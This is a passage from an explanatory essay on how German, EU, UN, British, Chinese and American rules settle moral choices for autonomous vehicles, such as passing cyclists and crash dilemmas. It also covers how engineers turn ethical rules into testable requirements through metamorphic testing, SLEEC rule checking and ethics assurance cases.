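Saving more people has stronger support, until it conflicts with fairness. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found that people in a virtual car generally spared as many others as possible. But when participants in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* rated whole algorithms for moral acceptability from 1 to 7, the utilitarian one scored 3.97, a Rawlsian one 4.28 and a hybrid 5. In everyday driving, the two principles can lead to different paths past the same cyclist, and the large surveys about deaths did not ask people how they would divide such small risks.

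These opinions may also change once the cars are common. Awad and colleagues expect preferences could shift when real people die and the public learns their names, and they offer the Moral Machine as a baseline for measuring the change. The ban on ranking people by sex, race or status is firm enough to fix before release because it rests on long-standing principles as well as surveys. The weight a car gives to its passenger's safety compared with a cyclist's has no such foundation. A regulator may still have to set that weight before the first car is sold, but it would be choosing between reasonable views and should schedule a review.

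## What moral requirements does vehicle regulation already contain?

Germany and the European Union forbid a car to treat people in certain ways, however good its safety record. The UN rules of June 2026, Britain's statute and American practice mostly require a car to be safe enough overall and let the manufacturer decide how the car treats each person.

### Germany's limits on dilemmas

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to consider the ethics of automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Several of them concern accidents:

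- Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise in the first place.
- If danger is unavoidable, the car must accept harm to animals or property where this prevents injury to people.
- The software may not distinguish between people by features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
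- People who take part in creating the risks of travel may not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The commission likewise refused to let software sacrifice one person to save several, but it could accept programming that lowers everyone's risk in advance, while nobody knows who the victims will be. A policy of always steering towards the smaller group fits both descriptions, because it lowers the average person's risk of death in advance but sacrifices one person to save several when a crash happens. The commission acknowledged that its members did not fully agree on such cases.

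The commission also thought that nobody could write a clear standard for a genuine choice between one life and another, because the choice depends on the particular situation, including how the people involved behave. A court can consider those details afterwards, and may find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but was not to blame. A programmer would have to turn that judgement into a general rule beforehand. The commission therefore wanted an independent public body to collect lessons from accidents involving automated vehicles.

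This implies that some dilemmas can't be settled properly during development, which is an objection to the idea that designers must settle them all then. But it shows only that any rule would be open to dispute. The car will still do something in the crash, and the commission's own bans already exclude some options.

In 2021, the German parliament wrote part of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which covers cars that drive themselves within an approved area. The car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option causes some harm, the system must consider the importance of what would be harmed, with human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weight lives by personal characteristics. Parliament did not include the ban on offsetting victims or the protection for people who have no part in creating the risk,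 so manufacturers must still decide whether their cars should spare three people rather than one.

Section 1e also covers breaking traffic rules, and leaves part of that decision until the car is on the road. If the car can continue only by breaking the law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, it must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who may approve it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone. A car behind a slow cyclist can lawfully continue at her speed, so it would presumably have to stay behind her.

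Few cars have had to meet these requirements in regular service. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that a commercial service needs approval for the vehicle, an approved operating area, road registration and a passenger transport permit, and that most German projects are still trials or pilots. However, authorities can use the approval of operating areas to keep the cars off roads where disputed choices would often arise.

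### The European Union's clauses

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has more moral content than section 1e. Under its performance requirements:

- The ADS must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".
- If it can't avoid risking one life or another, it may not weight people by personal characteristics.
- It may not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside.
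- In avoiding a collision or reducing its severity, it should take the vulnerability of road users into account.
- After an accident, it must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition.

The ban on weighting people follows the German law closely. The clause about people outside the vehicle would rule out the egoistic setting on the ethical knob that Contissa and colleagues imagined. But the clause would not stop a car from putting outsiders ahead of its own passengers.

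The clause is harder to apply to the cyclist and the lorry. A planner that counts everyone's harm equally takes the path close to the cyclist, where she bears 87% of the expected harm. This path is lawful if "subordinated" refers to the weights in the cost function, but its legality is doubtful if the word refers to the result. The clause on vulnerability favours the path near the lorry, but the Commission wrote "should" there and "shall" in the other clauses. A manufacturer could probably defend any of the three paths.

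The clause may not apply to passing a cyclist, because the Commission put it among the requirements for critical scenarios and passing a cyclist is normally a "nominal" one. In nominal driving, the ADS has to keep "appropriate distances from other road users" and adapt to the traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. The regulation gives no figure for an appropriate distance. Protecting human life takes priority over the flow of traffic, but that doesn't determine which path to take when every path puts somebody's life at a small risk.

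The passing distance comes from ordinary traffic law, which the regulation requires the ADS to obey. In Germany, a driver overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, so an autonomous car must do the same, and must wait if there isn't room. Lawmakers wrote this rule for human drivers, but it determines more of how the car must treat the cyclist than any of the clauses written for autonomous vehicles.

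The Commission sets a numerical limit for one everyday conflict, between stopping quickly and protecting standing passengers. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor of a shuttle bus, so where no specific traffic rule applies, the combined horizontal acceleration of such a vehicle may not exceed 2.4 m/s². At that limit, a shuttle needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with about 4 metres if it brakes fully on a dry road. The regulation allows harder braking when the risks to occupants and other road users justify it, such as in an emergency. Designers still have to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before the shuttle brakes hard enough to risk injuring its passengers.

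The clause on accidents might not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the woman trapped beneath it. After a crash, the vehicle may not resume normal operation until the automated driving system or a human operator has confirmed that it is in a safe operational state. But it may first perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Cruise's software was pulling over because it had misclassified the crash. The priority given to human life would have counted against moving, but only if the car had detected someone underneath.

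The regulation also covers fewer vehicles than its general wording suggests. It applies to passenger and goods transport in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated parking. The Commission left Level 3 systems in private cars to a separate UN regulation on lane keeping. Most fully automated vehicles also depend on a small-series scheme, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU.

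The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to lift that limit for automated valet parking, and leaves the moral clauses unchanged. Its new parking rules are much stricter in requiring a parking system, which may drive at up to 30 km/h, to avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. This is a moral matter, although the rules present it as a technical specification, because it covers whether the car can detect a crawling toddler.

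The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the general safety of the automated driving system, and in doing so must take account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. In the parking tests, however, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

The argument for stating moral requirements in law is that the market may not produce them. Altunyaldiz, in *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles*, a 2020 report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU), notes that buyers may prefer cars that put their own safety first. Competition would then push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, so governments may need to standardise the ethical choices in the software. The EU clause on people outside the vehicle addresses this concern, at least in emergencies. Altunyaldiz would also leave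 the balance between fewer victims and efficient traffic to "the democratic legislator", but the EU has not yet legislated on that balance in a form that a planner could use.

### The UN's safety case

The UN rules are two texts with the same technical foundation. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026) describes such global regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to put into its own law.

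The UN vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted both GTR 26 and Regulation 185 in June 2026, but their legal status differs. GTR 26 is complete and will affect manufacturers when countries base rules on it. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote. Countries can object to it until late January 2027, according to the UN notice. The EU is likely to add Regulation 185 to its approval system, and will then have to decide how its own moral clauses fit with approvals other countries have granted under the UN text.

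Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the safety case, the manufacturer must identify the hazards in all the places the car will drive and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The authority reviews the argument and can ask for more tests.

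A manufacturer could claim in its safety case that its cars pass cyclists safely on every road in the operational design domain, and support this with thousands of simulated passes. The authority can check whether the simulations are realistic and whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable hazards. But if the manufacturer makes no claim about how its cars divide risk between cyclists and passengers, it has no reason to collect evidence on this.

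The rules contain little that applies to dilemmas. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft of GTR 26, quotes no requirement about personal characteristics or about people inside and outside the car. The closest requirement it quotes is that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". This works well when the car can only brake. If the car can choose whom to hit, a designer who took the requirement literally might program it to hit the motorcyclist with the helmet in Goodall's example, because the injury would be less severe.

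Sidley also quotes a requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". This could favour staying in lane, even though it sounds morally neutral. If a car swerves to save three people who have stepped into the road and hits a bystander, it has caused that collision. If it brakes instead and hits one of the three, a manufacturer could argue that they caused the collision by stepping into the road. This resembles Keeling's distinction between killing and letting die, though nothing Sidley quotes suggests the drafters had it in mind.

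The standard for overall safety is a competent and careful human driver. This standard gives more guidance on ordinary driving than on emergencies, while the German and EU clauses give more guidance on emergencies. Researchers can observe how much room careful drivers leave a cyclist, but nobody knows whom a careful driver would choose to hit, because drivers facing a collision rarely have time to choose.

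How much the careful-driver standard protects cyclists depends on how the manufacturer applies it. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed change to the official guidance under which manufacturers would explain their own method, and no method would be presumed better than another. One company might compare its fleet's predicted injury rate with that of careful drivers. Another might compare what the car and a careful driver do in the same scene. A fleet that passes cyclists too closely could meet the standard under the first method, because it has so few other crashes, but fail under the second.

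The guidance will probably come after Regulation 185 takes effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest. National authorities may therefore have to start judging safety cases before they have an agreed interpretation of the main standard.

### What the cars must record and report

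Regulators learn about choices that nobody settled before release mainly through in-service monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities. Manufacturers must also use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. The EU already requires them to report data on how approved vehicles perform in use.

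These systems are better at finding crashes than at finding unfair risks. The European Commission's regulation lists the events that a car must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and deliberately crossing a lane marking, which a car might do to pass a cyclist. But the car has to store a lane crossing only if a more serious event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, follows within 30 seconds. A car could pass cyclists at a distance of 60 centimetres every day, and the regulation would not require any record of it as long as nobody fell or swerved into the car's path.

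Regulators are trying to close this gap. In October 2026, the UN working group discussed safety performance indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs divides into lagging ones, such as injuries, and leading ones, such as near misses. Researchers had tested some leading indicators on American driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle in front. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would identify the crash about 88% of the time. But it can't measure how much room a car leaves beside a cyclist, so regulators would need another indicator for that.

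The European Commission also proposed that the UN rules define reportable events by measurable criteria and explicitly link the findings to corrective action and a review of the car's approval. Without that link, an authority might receive reports of the same behaviour for years and have no set point at which to reconsider the approval.

At the same meeting, Japan also warned that when a single AI model does all the driving, investigators may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then consider whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. So regulators are postponing some of their own choices until after the first cars receive approval.

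### Do animals count as road users?

In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with how technology affects animals, asked the drafters of the UN rules to include animals in the definition of "other road user". This would have changed whose interests the rules protect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the experts had reservations because the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and that some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the question in July, so WP.29 adopted the rules in June without the change.

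A later proposal would do something similar through the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "other road user" would include "sentient entities", such as children and animals, that may be in a car's path but can't be expected to react predictably to signals or traffic rules. The manufacturer's safety case would have to allow for their behaviour where relevant. A companion proposal would add animals to the guidance's examples of what a car may encounter. By early December 2026, the vote on the guidance had not taken place and neither proposal had official force.

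The difference matters because a car that avoids a deer only to protect its passengers has little reason to avoid a hedgehog. If animals were road users, a manufacturer might have to show that its cars posed no unreasonable risk to the hedgehog either. The German commission ranked preventing human injury above preventing harm to animals, and the EU regulation gives priority to human life. A UN definition that included animals would need a similar ranking, or a car might put its passengers at risk to spare a dog. The objection about insects is easier to meet, since the drafters could limit the duty to animals above a certain size.

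### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the moral content to a separate statement of safety principles, which ministers must prepare after consulting groups that include road users. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

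Ministers could satisfy both aims and still leave cyclists worse off. In an invented example, human drivers injure 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists over some distance, while autonomous vehicles injure 40 occupants and 25 cyclists over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 120 to 65, but injuries to cyclists rise from 20 to 25. The principles could forbid such a result, and ministers can revise them without a new Act. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

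The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They are similar to the body that the German commission wanted for learning from incidents. They would be most useful in dilemma cases, where a company that feared a lawsuit might be reluctant to explain why its car hit one person rather than another.

China has kept ethics and technical requirements separate. Its science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on driving automation in 2025, but these are guidance for developers, not conditions for selling a car. A national standard, GB 44721:2026, contains the binding requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In a Level 3 car, the system must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the human fails to take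 over. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that, according to China's industry ministry, the country's standards would build on GTR 26 with more detailed technical requirements. More detail makes a rule easier to check, but a standard can specify in detail how control is handed over without settling how a car divides risk.

In the United States, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) included "ethical considerations" among the 15 areas of its voluntary safety assessment for manufacturers. It recommended that companies openly develop their methods for resolving conflicts, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. A year later, NHTSA replaced the list with 12 elements, including cybersecurity and behaviour after a crash, but omitted ethics, which it left for further discussion.

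NHTSA is now updating that guidance, and the public comment period is due to close in July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters. Several would cover subjects with moral consequences, such as emergency crews, behaviour after a crash and compliance with different states' laws, but none is specifically about ethics or the distribution of risk.

The United States voted for GTR 26, but the vote doesn't make it American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), signatories are expected to start a domestic process for incorporating all or part of a global regulation, and to explain in writing if they decide they can't. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the text. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, but the UN rules set no performance thresholds. The same requirement would make it hard to copy the EU's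 moral clauses. American regulators could much more easily adopt a minimum passing distance than an instruction to give human life the highest priority.

Most states' traffic laws already contain a moral requirement. They typically require drivers to leave at least three feet when passing a cyclist, and driverless cars have to comply. Some other states require only a "safe" distance, so a company operating across the country either programs different distances for different states or uses the largest everywhere. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace differing state rules on automated vehicles with a federal framework.

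### What each approach settles before release

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Settled before release | Left for later or for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 1e | In force | Human life comes first; no weighting by personal characteristics | Whether numbers count; whether to break a traffic rule, which a human supervisor decides case by case |
| EU regulation of 2022 | In force, mostly for small series | As in Germany, and people outside are not subordinate to people inside | What this means for everyday risk |
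| UN Regulation 185 | Objections possible until late January 2027 | Audited safety management; a safety case; at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | How risk is divided; lessons from monitoring |
| GTR 26 | Adopted as a template for national rules | Largely the same as Regulation 185, where a country adopts it | Whether each country adopts it |
| UK Act | Passed; full implementation planned for 2027 | At least the safety of careful and competent drivers | The content of the safety principles, which ministers can revise |
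| China's standard | Published; applies from July 2027 | Technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 | Ethical questions, on which there is separate guidance |
| US federal practice | Voluntary guidance; recalls | No binding rule specific to automated driving | Most choices, within state traffic law |

The German and EU approach protects people regardless of a manufacturer's goodwill or accident statistics. A company accused of ranking victims by age can't defend itself by showing that its cars have few accidents. This approach suits the few principles that people already agree on. It works less well for deciding how much risk a cyclist should bear, because lawmakers who don't know the right division of risk tend to write words such as "appropriate", which leaves manufacturers to set the amount.

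The UN approach suits questions that regulators expect to learn more about. Regulators don't have to set a passing distance before anyone has seen how cyclists react to a large fleet, and companies must keep looking for problems. Its weakness is that the manufacturer largely decides what to prove and how. If an authority never asks how a car distributes risk, it may approve the car without anyone outside the company knowing how much risk cyclists face.

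The American approach has let companies put large fleets on the road early, and much of the evidence that driverless cars prevent injuries comes from the United States. It also lets each company decide, within traffic law, how to divide the remaining risk, until a regulator finds a defect or someone sues.

Regulators can combine these approaches. The EU already does to some extent, since its regulation contains both moral clauses and a duty to show that the car is free of unreasonable risk. Regulators could go further by requiring every safety case to report the expected harm to passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers separately. Countries could ask for those figures without first agreeing on how harm should be divided among the groups. If the figures showed cyclists faring worse than they do among human drivers, an authority could question the design before the first car was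 sold.

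## How does a moral rule become a requirement that can be tested?

A law can ban cars that favor one person's life over another's, but engineers can't test a car against that rule until they know what to measure and which results count as failures. The German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics specify neither. Manufacturers have to work out both in steps, and each step can leave out part of the original rule.

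### From principle to evidence

| Step | Example for this rule | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Every person's life counts equally | How to apply it when people's situations differ |
| Legal clause | No weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable | Everyday driving |
| System requirement | The planner receives no data on age, sex or disability | Unequal detection by the cameras |
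| Measurable criterion | If two scenes differ only in such a characteristic, the car's paths differ by less than 10 cm | Smaller differences, and good reasons for larger ones |
| Test scenario | 300 pairs of simulated emergencies | Situations that nobody simulated |
| Evidence | Results that the manufacturer shows to the authority | Whatever the authority doesn't check |

The clause doesn't define "personal characteristics". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes guidance on the regulation, but *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) contains no guidance in its main text on the sections with the moral clauses. A later addendum with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) adds none. The regulation gives manufacturers more help with total risk, as a footnote suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation.

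The simplest system requirement is to keep data on personal characteristics out of the planner. An inspector can check this by reading the planner's list of inputs. But an end-to-end system receives images of people and may respond to their height or clothing, so its requirement has to describe how the car behaves.

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes such a requirement. Its method, metamorphic testing, compares the car's behaviour in two related scenes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in either:

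$$r(s_i)=r(s_j)\ \text{and}\ p(s_i)\neq p(s_j)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(s_i)=\pi(s_j)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scenes; $r$ covers the features that may affect the car's behaviour, such as speed; $p$ covers protected characteristics; and $\pi$ is what the car does. Two simulated drives may differ slightly for harmless reasons, so testers usually need some tolerance. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) allows differences below a small threshold set in advance. Choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision, because a limit of 50 cm could hide a much closer pass in one of the scenes.

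*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* illustrates the method with a commercial simulator and its built-in driving system. In one scene, a car travelling at 100 km/h had a woman in front of it and a girl in the lane to the left, and it tended to hit the girl. The software may swerve left whoever is there, so a tester would have to swap the woman and the girl and run the scene again to check for a bias against children.

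If 300 pairs of scenes show no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs would show one, provided the 300 are a random sample of the relevant emergencies. Unequal detection can take far more data to find. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* cites research in which the rate at which vision models missed pedestrians was about 20% higher for children than for adults. If a camera system missed 5% of adults and 6% of children, a tester would need roughly 8,000 images of each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

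The authority may never see a comparison of how reliably a car's cameras detect children and adults. According to the 2025 addendum by Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer's safety analysis must cover how the car makes decisions, including in emergencies. The authority spot-checks whether the supporting argument is "understandable and logical", and it can inspect confidential analysis at the manufacturer's premises. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its planner has no data on age without ever having tested the cameras for this difference.

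### Children and wheelchair users

If applied literally, the formula would fail a car that slows down more for a child than for an adult. Yet children are more likely to run into the road, and the European Commission requires cars to anticipate danger around vulnerable road users. A planner can meet both requirements if its designers separate the probability of a collision, the severity of the injury and the weight given to the person's harm. The ban clearly covers the weight, but it seems to allow the car to predict that a child may run out, because that prediction is about how she moves and not how much her life counts.

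Severity is harder to classify. Suppose a car is equally likely to hit either of two pedestrians, and its injury formula gives a severity of 0.4 for a 30-year-old and 0.8 for an 80-year-old. A planner that minimises expected harm steers towards the younger person, although nobody gave age a weight. The manufacturer could use one severity figure for all pedestrians, but the car would then sometimes cause a worse injury than necessary. Under the regulation, cars should also take road users' vulnerability into account in emergencies. This is a reason to keep the two figures, but the wording doesn't make clear which approach is lawful.

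The regulation lists wheelchair users, alongside cyclists and pedestrians, among the road users a car must detect and respond to. A car can therefore treat them as a distinct kind of road user because of how they move. A wheelchair user can't step back onto the kerb and may be hidden behind a parked car, so the autonomous vehicle should give her more time. But counting her life for more or less than another pedestrian's would be weighting lives by physical condition.

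A better test would allow the car to take more care around vulnerable people, but not less. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* also describes comparisons in which a result must rise or fall. A tester could require that the car never drives faster or leaves less room when an adult is replaced with a child or a wheelchair user. The tester could then require equal treatment only when the car can no longer avoid endangering someone's life.

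### Which path past the cyclist do the clauses exclude?

In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, path A ran close to the cyclist and had the lowest total risk, path C ran close to the lorry and put most of the risk on the passenger, and path B ran between them. A manufacturer could defend any of the three under the European Commission's clauses on human life, people outside the car and vulnerability. The ban on weighting by personal characteristics probably doesn't rule out any of them either, because cycling is a way of travelling and not a personal trait.

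A different requirement could exclude path C, which is the safest for the cyclist. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that, in each scenario that matters for safety, the car doesn't increase the overall risk compared with human drivers. Suppose human drivers who pass cyclists on this road create a total risk of 3.3 millionths. Paths A and B would pass, with totals of 3.0 and 3.2, but path C would fail with 3.5. If the total for human drivers were 4, all three paths would pass.

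To get a single answer, the manufacturer needs a requirement about how the car distributes risk. For example, the earlier cap of 2 millionths on any one person's risk would allow only path B, and engineers could test in simulation whether the car stays within the cap. But they couldn't derive that limit from the clauses, so someone would have to choose it.

### Writing rules with exceptions

Lawyers and ethicists often write rules with exceptions, but rarely cost functions. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere use a language for such rules called SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes the language and a program that checks the rules. A rule takes the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z", often with a deadline. For example,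 a care robot must start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open.

Even the word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless she is also highly distressed. Earlier work treated "unless" as a logical "or", which can give different results depending on how the exceptions are grouped. The paper instead puts the exceptions in order and gives each its own response.

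A small set of invented driving rules shows how a conflict can hide:

1. When an ambulance approaches from behind, pull over within 15 seconds, unless a pedestrian is at the kerb.
2. When a cyclist comes alongside, do not pull over for 20 seconds.
3. When a cyclist comes alongside near a school, do not pull over for 10 seconds.

Each rule sounds reasonable, but the rules can conflict, and trying one example may not reveal this. Suppose the cyclist appears at second 0. If the ambulance appears at second 3, the car must pull over by second 18, but rule 2 forbids it from doing so until second 20. If the ambulance appears at second 8 instead, the car has until second 23 and can obey both rules by pulling over after second 20.

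The checker finds this by translating the rules into logical formulas about events and times. Suppose the cyclist comes alongside at time $c$ and the ambulance appears at time $a$, with nobody at the kerb. The car can't obey both rules if the forbidden period covers the whole of the required one:

$$c \le a \quad\text{and}\quad a+15 \le c+20$$

The rules conflict whenever the ambulance appears up to 5 seconds after the cyclist. A solver, a program that searches for values that make such formulas true, might return $c=0$ and $a=3$. The checker then shows the user that sequence of events and highlights the parts of the rules that conflict. It can also find a conflict when the ambulance appears first and a cyclist arrives before the car has pulled over.

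To check whether rule 3 is redundant, the program searches for a sequence of events that obeys rules 1 and 2 but breaks rule 3. It finds none, because rule 2 already forbids pulling over for longer. Whoever wrote rule 3 may have wanted to give cyclists near schools extra protection, and can now see that the rule doesn't provide any.

People could try to resolve the conflict by adding "unless a cyclist is alongside" to rule 1. But the car would check that exception only when it detected the ambulance, so if a cyclist was alongside at that moment, the car would not have to pull over for that ambulance even after the cyclist had gone. People could instead give the car 40 seconds to pull over when a cyclist is alongside. That works for one cyclist, but on a busy route a new cyclist every 15 seconds would keep renewing the ban. The checker can help people find such problems, but they still have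 to decide how to weigh the cyclist's safety against the patient's.

The program also checks whether the rules stop a system from doing its job, and whether they still allow something the rule writers listed as a concern. Feng and colleagues tried it on 233 rules that a group including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and several engineers had written for nine systems. The group had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the program found 20 conflicts that arose only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules and 38 cases in which the rules failed to prevent a listed concern. It took less than a minute to analyse each system.

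Two of the nine systems involved driving. The 19 rules for how autonomous vehicles give way to emergency vehicles contained 4 conflicts, 2 redundancies and 9 gaps. The 28 rules for a system that keeps human drivers attentive contained 8 conflicts and were so strict that the system couldn't achieve two of its main purposes. These results show that careful people miss conflicts, though the rules' writers also co-authored the study. The study didn't test whether the corrected rules made any machine behave better.

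Non-technical users can find a checker's reports hard to follow. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports this problem with an earlier checker and proposes using a language model to help. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) simplified the reports and tested them with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved problems faster with the new version, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed. It helped less with gaps when it listed many rules that might be relevant.

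Engineers can also use the rules while a system is operating. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns them into a model that runs with the system and sets its obligations as conditions change. A car could use such a model alongside a learned planner, but it would still need its cameras to recognise the ambulance and the cyclist.

### An argument for the car's ethics

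A rule checker can show that requirements are consistent, but not that the finished car meets them. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose an "ethics assurance case" that covers the whole process. Like a safety case, it backs each claim with evidence. The developer has to show that:

- its engineers followed suitable professional standards;
- it has specified the car's ethics adequately, and they fit the law and social norms where the car will drive;
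- it has stated how the car trades one risk against another, and has turned this into design requirements;
- the car meets those requirements;
- it finds behaviour that later conflicts with them, and corrects it as far as is reasonably practicable.

The third claim depends on a "risk profile", a statement of how a design balances different people's risks. British law requires developers to reduce a system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but Menon and Alexander point out that several designs may meet this standard and distribute the risk differently. They describe two basic profiles. Under "fairness in improvement", developers try to reduce every risk by the same amount, while under "fairness in outcome", they try to bring every risk down to the same level.

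The two profiles can lead to different paths past the cyclist. Suppose human drivers expose the cyclist to a risk of 4 in a million and the passenger to a risk of 2 in a million. Path A reduces the cyclist's risk by 1.4 in a million and the passenger's by 1.6, so it comes closest to improving both equally. Path B leaves the cyclist's risk at 1.7 in a million and the passenger's at 1.5, so it comes closest to giving both the same risk. Path C increases the passenger's risk and fits neither profile.

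A company that chose equal outcomes could require that neither person's risk be more than 1.25 times the other's. Path B would meet this requirement, which engineers could test in thousands of simulated passes. They would also need a limit on total risk, because a car could satisfy the ratio just by making its passenger less safe.

Menon and Alexander also want developers to record who is exposed to each risk, what causes it, and how near or distant the harm is. This record would include harm that crash statistics miss, such as a delayed ambulance. They think developers should publicly disclose these trade-offs so that a pedestrian can find out whether a car puts its passengers first.

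Disclosure would help the cyclist, who currently can't find out which path a company has chosen or why. But the assurance case doesn't determine which profile is fair. A company could favour its passengers and still support most of the claims with good evidence. The claim about social norms is the most likely to prevent this, and there the developer would face the same lack of public agreement as a regulator. There is also less evidence for this method than for the rule checker, because Menon and Alexander left a case study to future work.

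### Requirements that nobody wrote

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start with the values people want a system to respect. They turn these values into goals, break the goals into tasks, and automatically translate the tasks into SLEEC rules. If the checker finds a conflict, people can trace it to the underlying values and negotiate.

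They tested this on body sensors that monitor a patient's health. A conflict arose when a patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the sensors were tracking her outdoors. Respecting her wishes meant stopping, but switching off the sensors would have compromised the system. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer agreed to make the data anonymous and change how the sensors transmitted it. They then removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

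The method revealed the disagreement, but no patient took part in the negotiation, and the rule that protected the patient's choice was the one that disappeared. A car maker's engineers could similarly negotiate a passing distance among themselves, without involving any cyclists. The trial was also small and did not involve a vehicle.

Even a well-run negotiation covers only the situations that people think of. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why requirements remain incomplete. We expect human drivers to act reasonably, but it is very hard to write down what "reasonable" means in every situation. Engineers also can't model features of the world that they don't know about, and the autonomous system may change its surroundings.

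Translating a requirement for the whole car into requirements for its parts causes further difficulties. Leahy and colleagues use the example of stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Engineers have to specify what the sensors must detect, what the planner must decide and how the car must carry out the decision. They may be able to verify each part separately, but showing that the parts together produce the intended behaviour is much harder.

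A rule checker can't fill these gaps because it finds only contradictions among written rules and misses dilemmas that nobody wrote down. The three rules about the ambulance, for example, don't cover lorries. Rules that covered pedestrians only at crossings could be consistent and still leave out someone like Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed away from a crossing. The check for gaps has the same limit, since it covers only the concerns that people have listed.

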